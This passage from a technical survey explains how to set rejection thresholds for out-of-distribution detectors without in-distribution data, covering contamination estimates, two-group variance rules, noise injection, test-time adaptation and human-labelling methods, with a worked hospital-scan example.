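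How often the user recalculates the threshold also matters. Suppose a hospital rejects the 5% of each month's scans with the highest scores. If a new protocol eliminates faulty scans, the hospital will still reject 5%, all of them good. It will also reject only 5% in a month when a scanner breaks and 30% of scans are faulty. If the hospital instead kept the first month's threshold, the rejection rate would change with the share of OOD scans, and the staff would notice. In the normal example, a threshold of 1.95 rejects 5% of the stream at first, 2.5% if OOD scans disappear and about 17% if they rise to 30%.

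### A cautious threshold when OOD inputs are rare

A rough upper limit for p, the OOD share of the stream, is enough to guarantee an acceptance rate for ID inputs. If the detector rejects a share q of a large stream, it rejects at most q/(1 − p) of the ID inputs, because at worst every rejected input is ID. A user who sets p to its upper limit and rejects at most 0.05(1 − p) of the stream therefore accepts at least 95% of ID inputs, whatever the two score distributions look like.

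If a hospital is sure that at most 5% of its scans are OOD, it can reject the highest-scoring 4.75%. In the normal example, with p equal to 5%, this gives a threshold of about 1.99, which accepts 97.7% of ID scans and catches about half of the OOD ones. A cautious threshold based on 100 labelled ID scores performs about as well, accepting 98.0% of ID scans and catching 48% of OOD ones.

The same rule becomes nearly useless when OOD inputs are common. If p could be as high as 0.3, the user may reject only 3.5% of the stream. If p is 0.3, even a perfect detector can then catch at most 12% of OOD inputs. Like conformal calibration, the rule gives no guarantee about OOD inputs.

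### Estimating contamination without ID inputs

Researchers in anomaly detection, who look for unusual entries in a dataset, have the same difficulty. They call the proportion of anomalies the contamination factor and commonly set the threshold so that the detector flags this proportion of the data.

In *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023) estimate this factor from unlabelled data. They score the data with several detectors, fit a mixture model to the scores, and calculate the probability that the more extreme groups are anomalies. This gives a probability distribution for p rather than a single estimate. On 22 datasets, thresholds based on the mean of this distribution gave better detection than several alternatives.

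The two scanners are still a problem for this method. It replaces the missing ID inputs with assumptions about how anomalies score and group together, and a stream of good scans from two machines could violate those assumptions. But a distribution for p is more informative than a single number because it shows how uncertain the threshold is. Suppose the method finds that p is probably between 2% and 10%, and the true value is 5%. In the normal example, rejecting the top 2% of the stream accepts 99.4% of ID inputs and catches 29% of OOD inputs. Rejecting the top 10% accepts 93.1% and catches 70%. A hospital could decide whether that range is acceptable before it relies on the detector.

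### Splitting the scores into two compact groups

If ID and OOD scores form two separate clusters, a user can look for the gap between them without guessing p. Begon and Geurts propose choosing the threshold that minimises the variance within the two groups of scores it creates.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) used such a rule in *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, for classifiers that adapt to new data while in use. Their method, OWTTT, keeps a queue of recent scores and recalculates the threshold from it. Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, write the rule out clearly. It chooses the t that minimises

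V₁(t) + V₂(t),

where V₁(t) is the variance of the scores at or below t and V₂(t) is the variance of those above it.

The nine scans from the ROC example have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.45. A cut between 0.20 and 0.27 gives the two groups variances of 0.0039 and 0.0047, and no other cut gives a lower sum. The detector then accepts four of the five ID scans and rejects three of the four OOD scans, although the rule used no labels.

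A better-known rule, which Otsu published in 1979 for separating dark from light pixels, weights each variance by the size of its group:

G(t)V₁(t) + (1 − G(t))V₂(t).

With this weighting, the best threshold is always halfway between the means of the two groups. OWTTT's rule has no weights, so a group of 50 scores counts as much as a group of 950. The next table shows where both rules place the threshold in the normal example.

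| OOD share p | Threshold, unweighted | ID acceptance rate, unweighted | Threshold, Otsu | ID acceptance rate, Otsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 5% | −0.02 | 49% | 0.17 | 57% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 53% | 0.34 | 63% |
| 25% | 0.88 | 81% | 0.70 | 76% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 1.00 | 84% |

Both rules place the threshold midway between the two groups when half of the inputs are OOD. If no inputs are OOD, they place it in the middle of the ID scores, and the detector rejects half of all good inputs. The result is almost as bad when 5% are OOD. With the unweighted rule, the hospital's detector would reject 49 of its 50 bad scans but also about 480 of the 950 good ones.

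The rules do better when the groups are far apart, as Begon and Geurts require. If OOD scores have mean 6 instead of 2 and p is still 5%, Otsu's rule cuts at about 3 and separates the groups almost perfectly. The unweighted rule cuts at about 5, which also accepts practically all ID inputs but misses 16% of the OOD inputs. It cuts higher because raising the cut from 3 to 5 moves the lowest scores in the small OOD group into the much larger ID group, which reduces the OOD group's variance a lot and adds little to the ID group's.

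Both rules set the threshold at a gap in the scores, so the ID acceptance rate depends on where the gap falls and is not fixed at 95%. The user also cannot choose to miss fewer OOD inputs in exchange for more false alarms, as a hospital might want to.

Replacing every score h(x) with 10 + 3h(x) doesn't change which inputs either rule rejects, because the threshold moves with the scores. A nonlinear transformation such as exp(h(x)) may change which inputs they reject, even though the detector's AUROC stays the same, because it changes which scores look compact.

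The unweighted rule also needs a search step small enough for the range of the scores. According to Ye and colleagues, OWTTT tries thresholds between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. With ImageNet as ID data and photographs of scenes as OOD data, all the scores from the maximum concept matching (MCM) method could fit inside a single step, so none of the thresholds tried would separate them. Ye and colleagues instead divide the range between the lowest and highest scores seen so far into steps.

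### Experiments with mixed streams

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, applied the unweighted rule to CLIP. In their setting, the user supplies class names, and the system accepts or rejects each image as it arrives and classifies the ones it accepts. The system sets the threshold from a queue of 512 MCM scores.

To test the rule, they compared it with fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on six ID datasets, including ones of birds, cars, food and pets, each paired with four OOD datasets. They measured ID accuracy, which counts a rejected ID image as an error, and the OOD rejection rate, and combined the two in a harmonic mean. On average, the adaptive threshold beat every fixed one for three methods, including CLIP without adaptation. For two other methods, which update part of the model during use, it was about as good as the best fixed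 threshold.

This shows that a user with several different tasks is better off with the adaptive rule than with one threshold for all tasks. But the comparison favours the adaptive rule, because the scale of MCM scores changes with the number of class names, and the six datasets have between 10 and 200 classes. Cao and colleagues did not compare the rule with a threshold set on ID images, which would show how much a user loses by having no ID images. Their main experiments also use equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the mix in which the rule works best in the normal example.

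Cao and colleagues also developed a detector of their own, AdaND. It works as follows:

1. CLIP computes the MCM score of each incoming image, and the two-group rule labels the image as ID or OOD. These labels may be wrong, so researchers call them pseudo-labels.
2. A small detector, a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image features, learns from the pseudo-labels. It updates after every 128 entries in its queue, while CLIP itself stays unchanged.
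3. For the first ten updates, the system uses CLIP's decisions. After that it uses the new detector's scores, with a threshold that the two-group rule calculates from those scores.

They varied the OOD share from 0% to 75%. The table shows the results with ImageNet as ID data, averaged over four OOD datasets. "CLIP alone" means unchanged CLIP with the two-group threshold.

| OOD share | ID accuracy, CLIP alone | OOD rejection rate, CLIP alone | ID accuracy, AdaND | OOD rejection rate, AdaND |
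|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.7% | – | 64.0% | – |
| 25% | 51.0% | 84.7% | 62.5% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 53.4% | 82.4% | 62.2% | 88.7% |
| 75% | 55.6% | 79.6% | 61.5% | 85.5% |

The results for CLIP alone follow the same pattern as the normal example. As the OOD share rises, the rule moves the threshold towards the OOD scores, so the detector accepts more ID images and rejects a smaller share of OOD images.

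The row for 0% also shows roughly how many ID images the rule wrongly rejects. Both systems classify accepted images with the same unchanged CLIP model, so their ID accuracy can differ only because they reject different images. At least 16% of the ImageNet photographs must therefore be ones that CLIP alone rejected but would have classified correctly. For photographs of cars, the figure is at least 20%.

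AdaND's results are much steadier, though not on every dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and an OOD share of 25%, it rejected 75% of OOD images, while CLIP alone rejected 85%. The experiments did not test OOD shares between 0% and 25%, where many real shares probably lie.

### Injecting noise when there may be no OOD inputs

AdaND performs well on clean streams, which contain no OOD images, because it adds an image of random Gaussian noise after every eighth image, labels it OOD, and includes it in the threshold calculation. The user does not see the decisions about these added images. Cao and colleagues found that without the noise images, the detector labelled many ID images as OOD when the stream was clean. Its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.5% on clean ImageNet and from 86.2% to 56.8% on food photographs.

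The two-group rule always divides the scores, so on a clean stream it puts some ID inputs in the upper group unless other inputs are added to fill it. In the normal example, suppose one noise image is added to a clean stream for every eight inputs, and noise scores have mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The unweighted rule then moves its cut from 0 to about 4.4, and the detector accepts almost every ID input.

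The disadvantage is that real OOD inputs may look more like ID inputs than like noise, so the rule may put them in the lower group. Cao and colleagues tested different amounts of noise. The table shows their results with CIFAR-100 as ID data.

| Noise images added | ID accuracy, clean stream | ID accuracy, mixed stream | OOD rejection rate, mixed stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 61.7% | 90.4% |
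| one per 8 inputs | 62.7% | 63.9% | 82.0% |
| one per 4 inputs | 65.7% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| one per 2 inputs | 65.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% |

Each increase in noise makes the detector accept more inputs from both groups. One noise image per eight inputs nearly doubles accuracy on the clean stream and lowers OOD rejection on the mixed one by about 8 points. Cao and colleagues chose this amount for all their datasets. The rejection rate fell further on NINCO, a harder set of OOD images for ImageNet, from 78.0% without noise to 55.7% with it. Uniform, salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise gave similar results.

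With some other scores, noise would be a poor substitute for OOD inputs. For example, with Begon and Geurts's sum of scores, a threshold halfway between the ID photographs and the noise would accept most photographs from Tiny ImageNet. A hospital that wants to catch T2-weighted scans might do better to inject a few of them, if it can get them, but it would need to know in advance what kind of OOD input to expect.

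### When the threshold also trains the detector

In AdaND, a badly placed threshold also affects later decisions, because the detector learns from earlier ones. Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by always taking the pseudo-labels from unchanged CLIP. When they let the new detector produce its own pseudo-labels, results improved on some datasets, but on ImageNet the harmonic mean fell from 73.1% to 41.3%. They suspect that the detector's errors accumulated as it learned from them.

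Updating the classifier is also risky. Tent, one of the methods tested, adjusts some of CLIP's parameters to make it more confident about accepted images. OOD images that were wrongly accepted early on produced much larger adjustments than ID images did, often ten times as large. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, Tent rejected only 53% of OOD images, while unchanged CLIP rejected 98%.

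*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoEvo, which uses AdaND's adaptive threshold t but does not learn from borderline inputs. In the sign convention used here, with scores between 0 and 1, it learns only from inputs that score below (1 − γ)t or above (1 + γ)t, where γ sets the width of the margin. With t = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, it ignores inputs that score between 0.2 and 0.6. When an input scores above the margin, CoEvo adds names that match the image to its list of negative class names. When an input scores below the margin, it adds names that are very unlike the image to the same list.

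A margin around the threshold protects against errors near it, but not against a threshold in the wrong place. Suppose the example with normally distributed scores contains no OOD inputs and the rule sets the threshold at 0. A system that ignored scores between −1 and 1 would still learn to treat the 16% of ID inputs that score above 1 as OOD.

TTL, a method by Ye and colleagues, applies the two-group rule twice. It first labels incoming images as ID or OOD, then divides those labelled OOD into confident and doubtful ones, because the doubtful ones probably include mislabelled ID images. TTL then learns text prompts that match the confident images but not the doubtful ones, and uses these prompts to correct the original scores. On ImageNet, this reduced the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 42.8% with the MCM score to 12.5%.

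Whether TTL helps depends on the score that produces its first labels. On OOD images that closely resemble ImageNet classes, TTL lowered the AUROC of the MCM score from 69.2% to 56.3%. When it started from FA, a stronger detector trained on ID images, TTL raised AUROC from 78.0% to 83.3%. A user without labels cannot tell whether TTL has improved or worsened detection, and the scores may form two clearer groups after adaptation even when many images are in the wrong group.

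*OODD*, by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), stores the features of the most OOD-like inputs seen so far and raises the scores of new inputs that resemble them, without using a threshold to assign pseudo-labels. This improves the ranking, but the rejection threshold still usually comes from ID data.

Someone using TTL without labels could apply the two-group rule to the corrected scores, but Ye and colleagues report only AUROC and FPR95, not how many ID inputs the detector would accept under that rule.

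## Labelling a small number of inputs in use

Begon and Geurts advise users to have people label some of the inputs received after release. For example, a radiologist marks some scans as ID or OOD, and the hospital sets the threshold from those scans' scores. Because each input has a single score, they expect a few labels to be enough for a stable threshold, though they add that the number depends on the OOD share p. They did not test how many labels a user needs, but the number is easy to calculate.

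### How many labels a user needs

If the hospital picks scans at random, it needs about n/(1 − p) labels to find n ID scans and n/p labels to find n OOD scans. The table uses n = 59, the smallest sample that gives 95% confidence that the detector will accept at least 95% of ID inputs.

| OOD share p | Labels to find 59 ID inputs | Labels to find 59 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 5,900 |
| 5% | 62 | 1,180 |
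| 10% | 66 | 590 |
| 50% | 118 | 118 |

When OOD inputs are rare, the user can fix the ID acceptance rate with few labels but learns almost nothing about the OOD rejection rate. At an OOD share of 1%, more than half of samples of 60 inputs contain no OOD input. At 5%, a sample of 62 contains about three. If the detector catches two of the three, a 95% confidence interval for the OOD rejection rate runs from 9% to 99%. Even with 59 OOD inputs, an estimate of 64% could be wrong by about 12 points either way.

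A user who worries more about missed OOD inputs can reverse the 59-sample rule by setting the threshold just below the lowest of 59 OOD scores. This gives 95% confidence that the detector rejects at least 95% of OOD inputs. In the normal example, this threshold would typically accept only about 39% of ID inputs.

### Labelling only the rejected inputs

Staff have to review rejected scans anyway, so the hospital gets these labels without extra work. But rejected scans are a biased sample. Suppose the hospital uses the threshold of 1.645 from the normal example. Every good scan that staff review then scores above 1.645, which puts it in the highest-scoring 5% of good scans. Moving the threshold to the 0.95-quantile of these good scans' scores would raise it to 2.81, and the detector would catch 21% of bad scans instead of 64%. Repeating this with the next batch of rejected scans would raise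 the threshold to 3.66 and reduce the share of bad scans caught to 5%.

The labels also make the detector look perfect, because every bad scan that the staff see is one it caught.

Random audits correct the bias. The hospital also labels each accepted scan with some probability v and counts each audited scan 1/v times, since it stands for the others that nobody checked. The estimated ID acceptance rate is then

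Â(t) = (total weight of labelled ID inputs with a score ≤ t) / (total weight of labelled ID inputs).

With v = 0.2 and the hospital's 1,000 scans, the staff label the 80 or so rejected scans and about 184 accepted ones. The accepted scans they label include three or four of the 18 bad scans that the detector missed. Each of these counts as five, so the estimate of the number missed is right on average. But finding one more or one fewer bad scan changes the estimate by five, and its standard deviation is about 8.5.

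### Spending the labels on the highest scores

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) describes a method that uses labels on high-scoring inputs but largely avoids this bias. The user starts with a large unlabelled sample that is mostly ID, labels the m inputs with the highest scores, and removes those that turn out to be OOD. All other inputs, including the unlabelled ones, stay in the sample. The user then sets the threshold from the remaining sample as if it were all ID.

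This works because the user never removes an ID score. Bashari and colleagues warn against dropping the highest scores without checking the inputs, which also removes unusual ID inputs and makes the threshold too strict. The table shows what each approach would do with the hospital's 1,000 scans, ignoring chance variation.

| Treatment of the 1,000 scores | Threshold | ID acceptance rate A | OOD rejection rate R |
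|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 1.95 | 97.5% | 52% |
| Drop the highest 50 unseen | 1.50 | 93.4% | 69% |
| Label the highest 50, drop the OOD ones | 1.69 | 95.4% | 62% |
| Label the highest 100, drop the OOD ones | 1.64 | 94.9% | 64% |

With 50 labels used this way, the hospital can set a threshold close to the one it would set if it knew the ID scores perfectly. Labelling 62 scans at random, which yields 59 ID scans, leads to a much more cautious threshold that typically catches only about 39% of bad scans. The targeted labels do better because they let the hospital use nearly all of its 1,000 scores.

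The last row falls slightly short of 95% because some low-scoring OOD scans remain in the sample and make it look larger than it is. Bashari and colleagues prove only approximate control of the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected, and only when the OOD scores meet certain conditions. On nine real datasets, they found that unlabelled OOD inputs in the sample made the detector too lenient, as in the first row. A score that ranks OOD inputs below ID ones, as some of the batch-normalization scores did, could instead make the detector too strict, and the labels would also go to the wrong inputs.

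### Controlling missed OOD inputs with human feedback

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, instead limit the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, 1 − R(t), to a chosen level such as 5%. They call this share the false positive rate because they treat ID as the positive class. The method does not fix the ID acceptance rate, which is as high as the limit on accepted OOD inputs allows. In the normal example, a 5% limit means accepting 64% of the hospital's 950 good scans, so staff would have to review the other 340 or so.

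Vishwakarma and colleagues defend this priority with the example of brain scans, where sending a good scan to an expert does less harm than diagnosing a scan the model cannot handle. With the sign of their scores reversed, the system works as follows:

1. At first, it sends every input to an expert, who labels it as ID or OOD.
2. For each candidate threshold t, it estimates the share of OOD inputs that score at most t. Once it accepts some inputs, it audits each of them with probability v and gives any OOD input found this way a weight of 1/v.
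3. It adds a safety margin ψ to each estimate.
4. It uses the highest threshold for which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%. If there is none, it keeps sending everything to the expert.
5. It repeats the calculation as new labels arrive.

The estimate divides by the number of OOD inputs so far, which the user does not know exactly because nobody labels those that pass without an audit. Dividing by the number of labelled OOD inputs instead would make the estimate slightly too high, which is the safe direction. If the detector misses 5% of OOD inputs and v = 0.2, the estimate would be about 5.2%.

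The margin has to be wide because the system recalculates the threshold constantly. An ordinary confidence interval can fail at any one check, and with thousands of checks it probably will at some point. The labels also depend on earlier thresholds, so the data are not independent. Vishwakarma and colleagues derive a margin that holds for all candidate thresholds at all times once there are enough OOD labels:

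ψ = √( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] ).

N is the number of OOD inputs so far, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The factor c is 1 while experts label everything and grows with the share of OOD inputs found through audits. If the two score distributions stay fixed, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of OOD inputs accepted stays within the limit from that point on.

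With 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.2, this guarantee's margin falls to 5% only after about 16,600 OOD inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues consider their constants pessimistic and use smaller ones in their experiments, chosen by simulating coin tosses, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their experimental results.

The test of the method used 100,000 simulated scores, with v = 0.2. The in-distribution and OOD scores were normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 4, and their means were 11.5 apart. The table shows how long the system took to find its first threshold, and how long it took for the share of OOD inputs accepted to come within 2 percentage points of the 5% limit.

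| OOD share p | Inputs before the first threshold | OOD inputs among them | Inputs until within 2 points of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 70,559 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 39,864 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 26,435 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 9,004 |

The system needs about 354 OOD inputs, whatever share of all inputs is OOD, and experts must label every input until they have found that many. A hospital with 1,000 scans a month, 5% of them OOD, would have to label every scan for seven months. By then it would also have about 6,700 labelled ID scans, far more than it needs to set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID scans.

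With CIFAR-10 photographs as ID data and several scores, the method accepted at most 5% of OOD images when the OOD data stayed the same. A fixed threshold that accepted 95% of ID images far exceeded this limit, and a version of the method without the safety margin sometimes did too.

A follow-up paper, *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), also uses the labels to improve the score. Once experts have found enough new OOD inputs, the system trains a small network on the classifier's features to separate these inputs from ID data, then sets a new threshold for the new score. In CIFAR-10 tests that started from the energy score, this eventually raised the ID acceptance rate by more than 40% over updating the threshold alone, while still accepting at most 5% of OOD images.

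Yamada and colleagues assume that the user has plenty of ID data from the start, so a user without any would first have to collect some. Their proof covers a version that estimates the error only from labels collected after the score was last trained. Their experiments also used all earlier labels, so they support the method but don't test the guarantee.

### When inputs change after release

In the normal example, a new scanner that raises the scores of all good scans by 0.5 lowers the ID acceptance rate from 95% to 87.4%. Such changes are a common cause of false alarms. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and all seven rejected many more correctly classified images. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) also reports alerts caused by changes in genuine recordings, as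 well as by new kinds of fakes.

A hospital can watch for this by labelling a random sample each month until it has 100 good scans, then counting how many the threshold rejects. If it treats 10 or more rejections as a warning, it will notice the new scanner in about 82% of months. When nothing has changed, the chance of a false warning is 2.8% a month, but 29% over a year. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes more generally that guarantees for a fixed sample size do not extend to continuous monitoring.

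Vishwakarma and colleagues' method behaves differently because its threshold depends only on OOD scores. In one simulation, they moved the ID scores closer to the OOD scores halfway through. The share of OOD inputs accepted stayed under control, but the ID acceptance rate fell. Given the distributions they used, the best possible ID acceptance rate would have dropped from about 84% to 80%.

If the OOD inputs change, the old labels no longer represent them, so Vishwakarma and colleagues use only the most recent OOD labels, such as the last 5,000 or 10,000. The system reports a change when the estimated share of OOD inputs it accepts exceeds 5% by more than the margin. It can then discard its labels and send every input to experts again.

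The version with recent labels was tested on CIFAR-10, with OOD images that changed after 50,000 inputs from digits, house numbers and textures to photographs that look more like the ID ones. The system then accepted too many OOD images for a while before recovering. It recovered sooner when it used fewer labels, but fewer labels also mean a wider margin and so a lower ID acceptance rate in the long run. Either number of labels would be impractical for a hospital, since at an OOD share of 5% it takes about 100,000 scans to collect 5,000 OOD labels.

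Yamada and colleagues found that when the OOD inputs change, an adapted score can at first do worse than a fixed one, because it is specialised for the old OOD inputs. In one of their tests, the share of OOD images accepted after the change rose higher with the adapted score than with a fixed score, but it soon fell below 5% again.

A user with a small labelling budget may gain more by using the labels to improve the score. In *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), physicians review at most 5% of a stream of medical images. CHILD recalculates a boundary with Otsu's rule as scores arrive and selects images just on the ID side of it for review. It then raises the scores of new images that resemble confirmed OOD images and lowers the scores of those that resemble confirmed ID images. Adding CHILD to the OODD detector reduced the average FPR95 on four datasets from 72.6% to 60.3%.

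Most of this gain came from two datasets. FPR95 fell from 51.3% to 22.4% on a dataset of tissue images, but only from 78.1% to 77.2% on a dataset of breast tumours. Having human labels mattered more than choosing images near the boundary. The average FPR95 was 62.5% when the system chose images at random, and 70.4% when it used its own predictions instead of human labels.

These FPR95 values do not measure how many ID images CHILD's own boundary would accept, and Otsu's rule can accept far too few ID images when OOD inputs are rare. Labelling images near the boundary cannot correct this without further assumptions, because those images are not a random sample of either the ID or the OOD images.

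### When labellers disagree about what counts as ID

All these calculations assume correct labels, and Yamada and colleagues leave labelling errors to future work. But experts do not always agree on what is ID. In an earlier project, annotators checked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and assigned none of its 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), two trained annotators re-examined each of these images using image searches and suggestions from AI models, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They judged 655 images to be OOD and 962 to be ID, and could not settle the other 980.

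Even confident labels were often wrong. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found an object from one of the classes in 197 of them.

A threshold set at the highest of 59 scores is particularly sensitive to labelling errors. If someone labels a faulty scan with a score of 4 as good, the threshold rises to at least 4, and in the normal example the detector then catches at most 2% of bad scans. With 1,000 labelled ID scans and the threshold at the 39th highest score, the same mistake would barely change the threshold.

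Some disagreements come from different definitions of OOD and would remain even if every expert were careful. CHILD asks physicians for a diagnosis or whether the image is within the system's intended use, and derives the ID or OOD label from a fixed list. These questions are easier to answer than whether an image is "in-distribution", but the choice of question affects the threshold. A brain scan with a clear diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease would count as ID under this rule even if it came from an unfamiliar scanner, which would make it OOD under the broad definition. A hospital that wants to detect unfamiliar scanners would also need to ask about the scanner.

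Researchers who build benchmarks can leave out unclear images, as *In or Out?* (2023) did, but a detector in use has to accept or reject them. A user can calculate the threshold twice, counting the disputed inputs first as OOD and then as ID. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labelled scans are disputed, about the same share as the unsettled images in ImageNet. Suppose also that they score like OOD scans in the normal example, and that 930 of the other scans are good. If the disputed scans count as OOD, the threshold is 1.645 and the detector catches 64% of the clearly bad scans. If they count as ID, the threshold is about 1.77 and it catches 59%.
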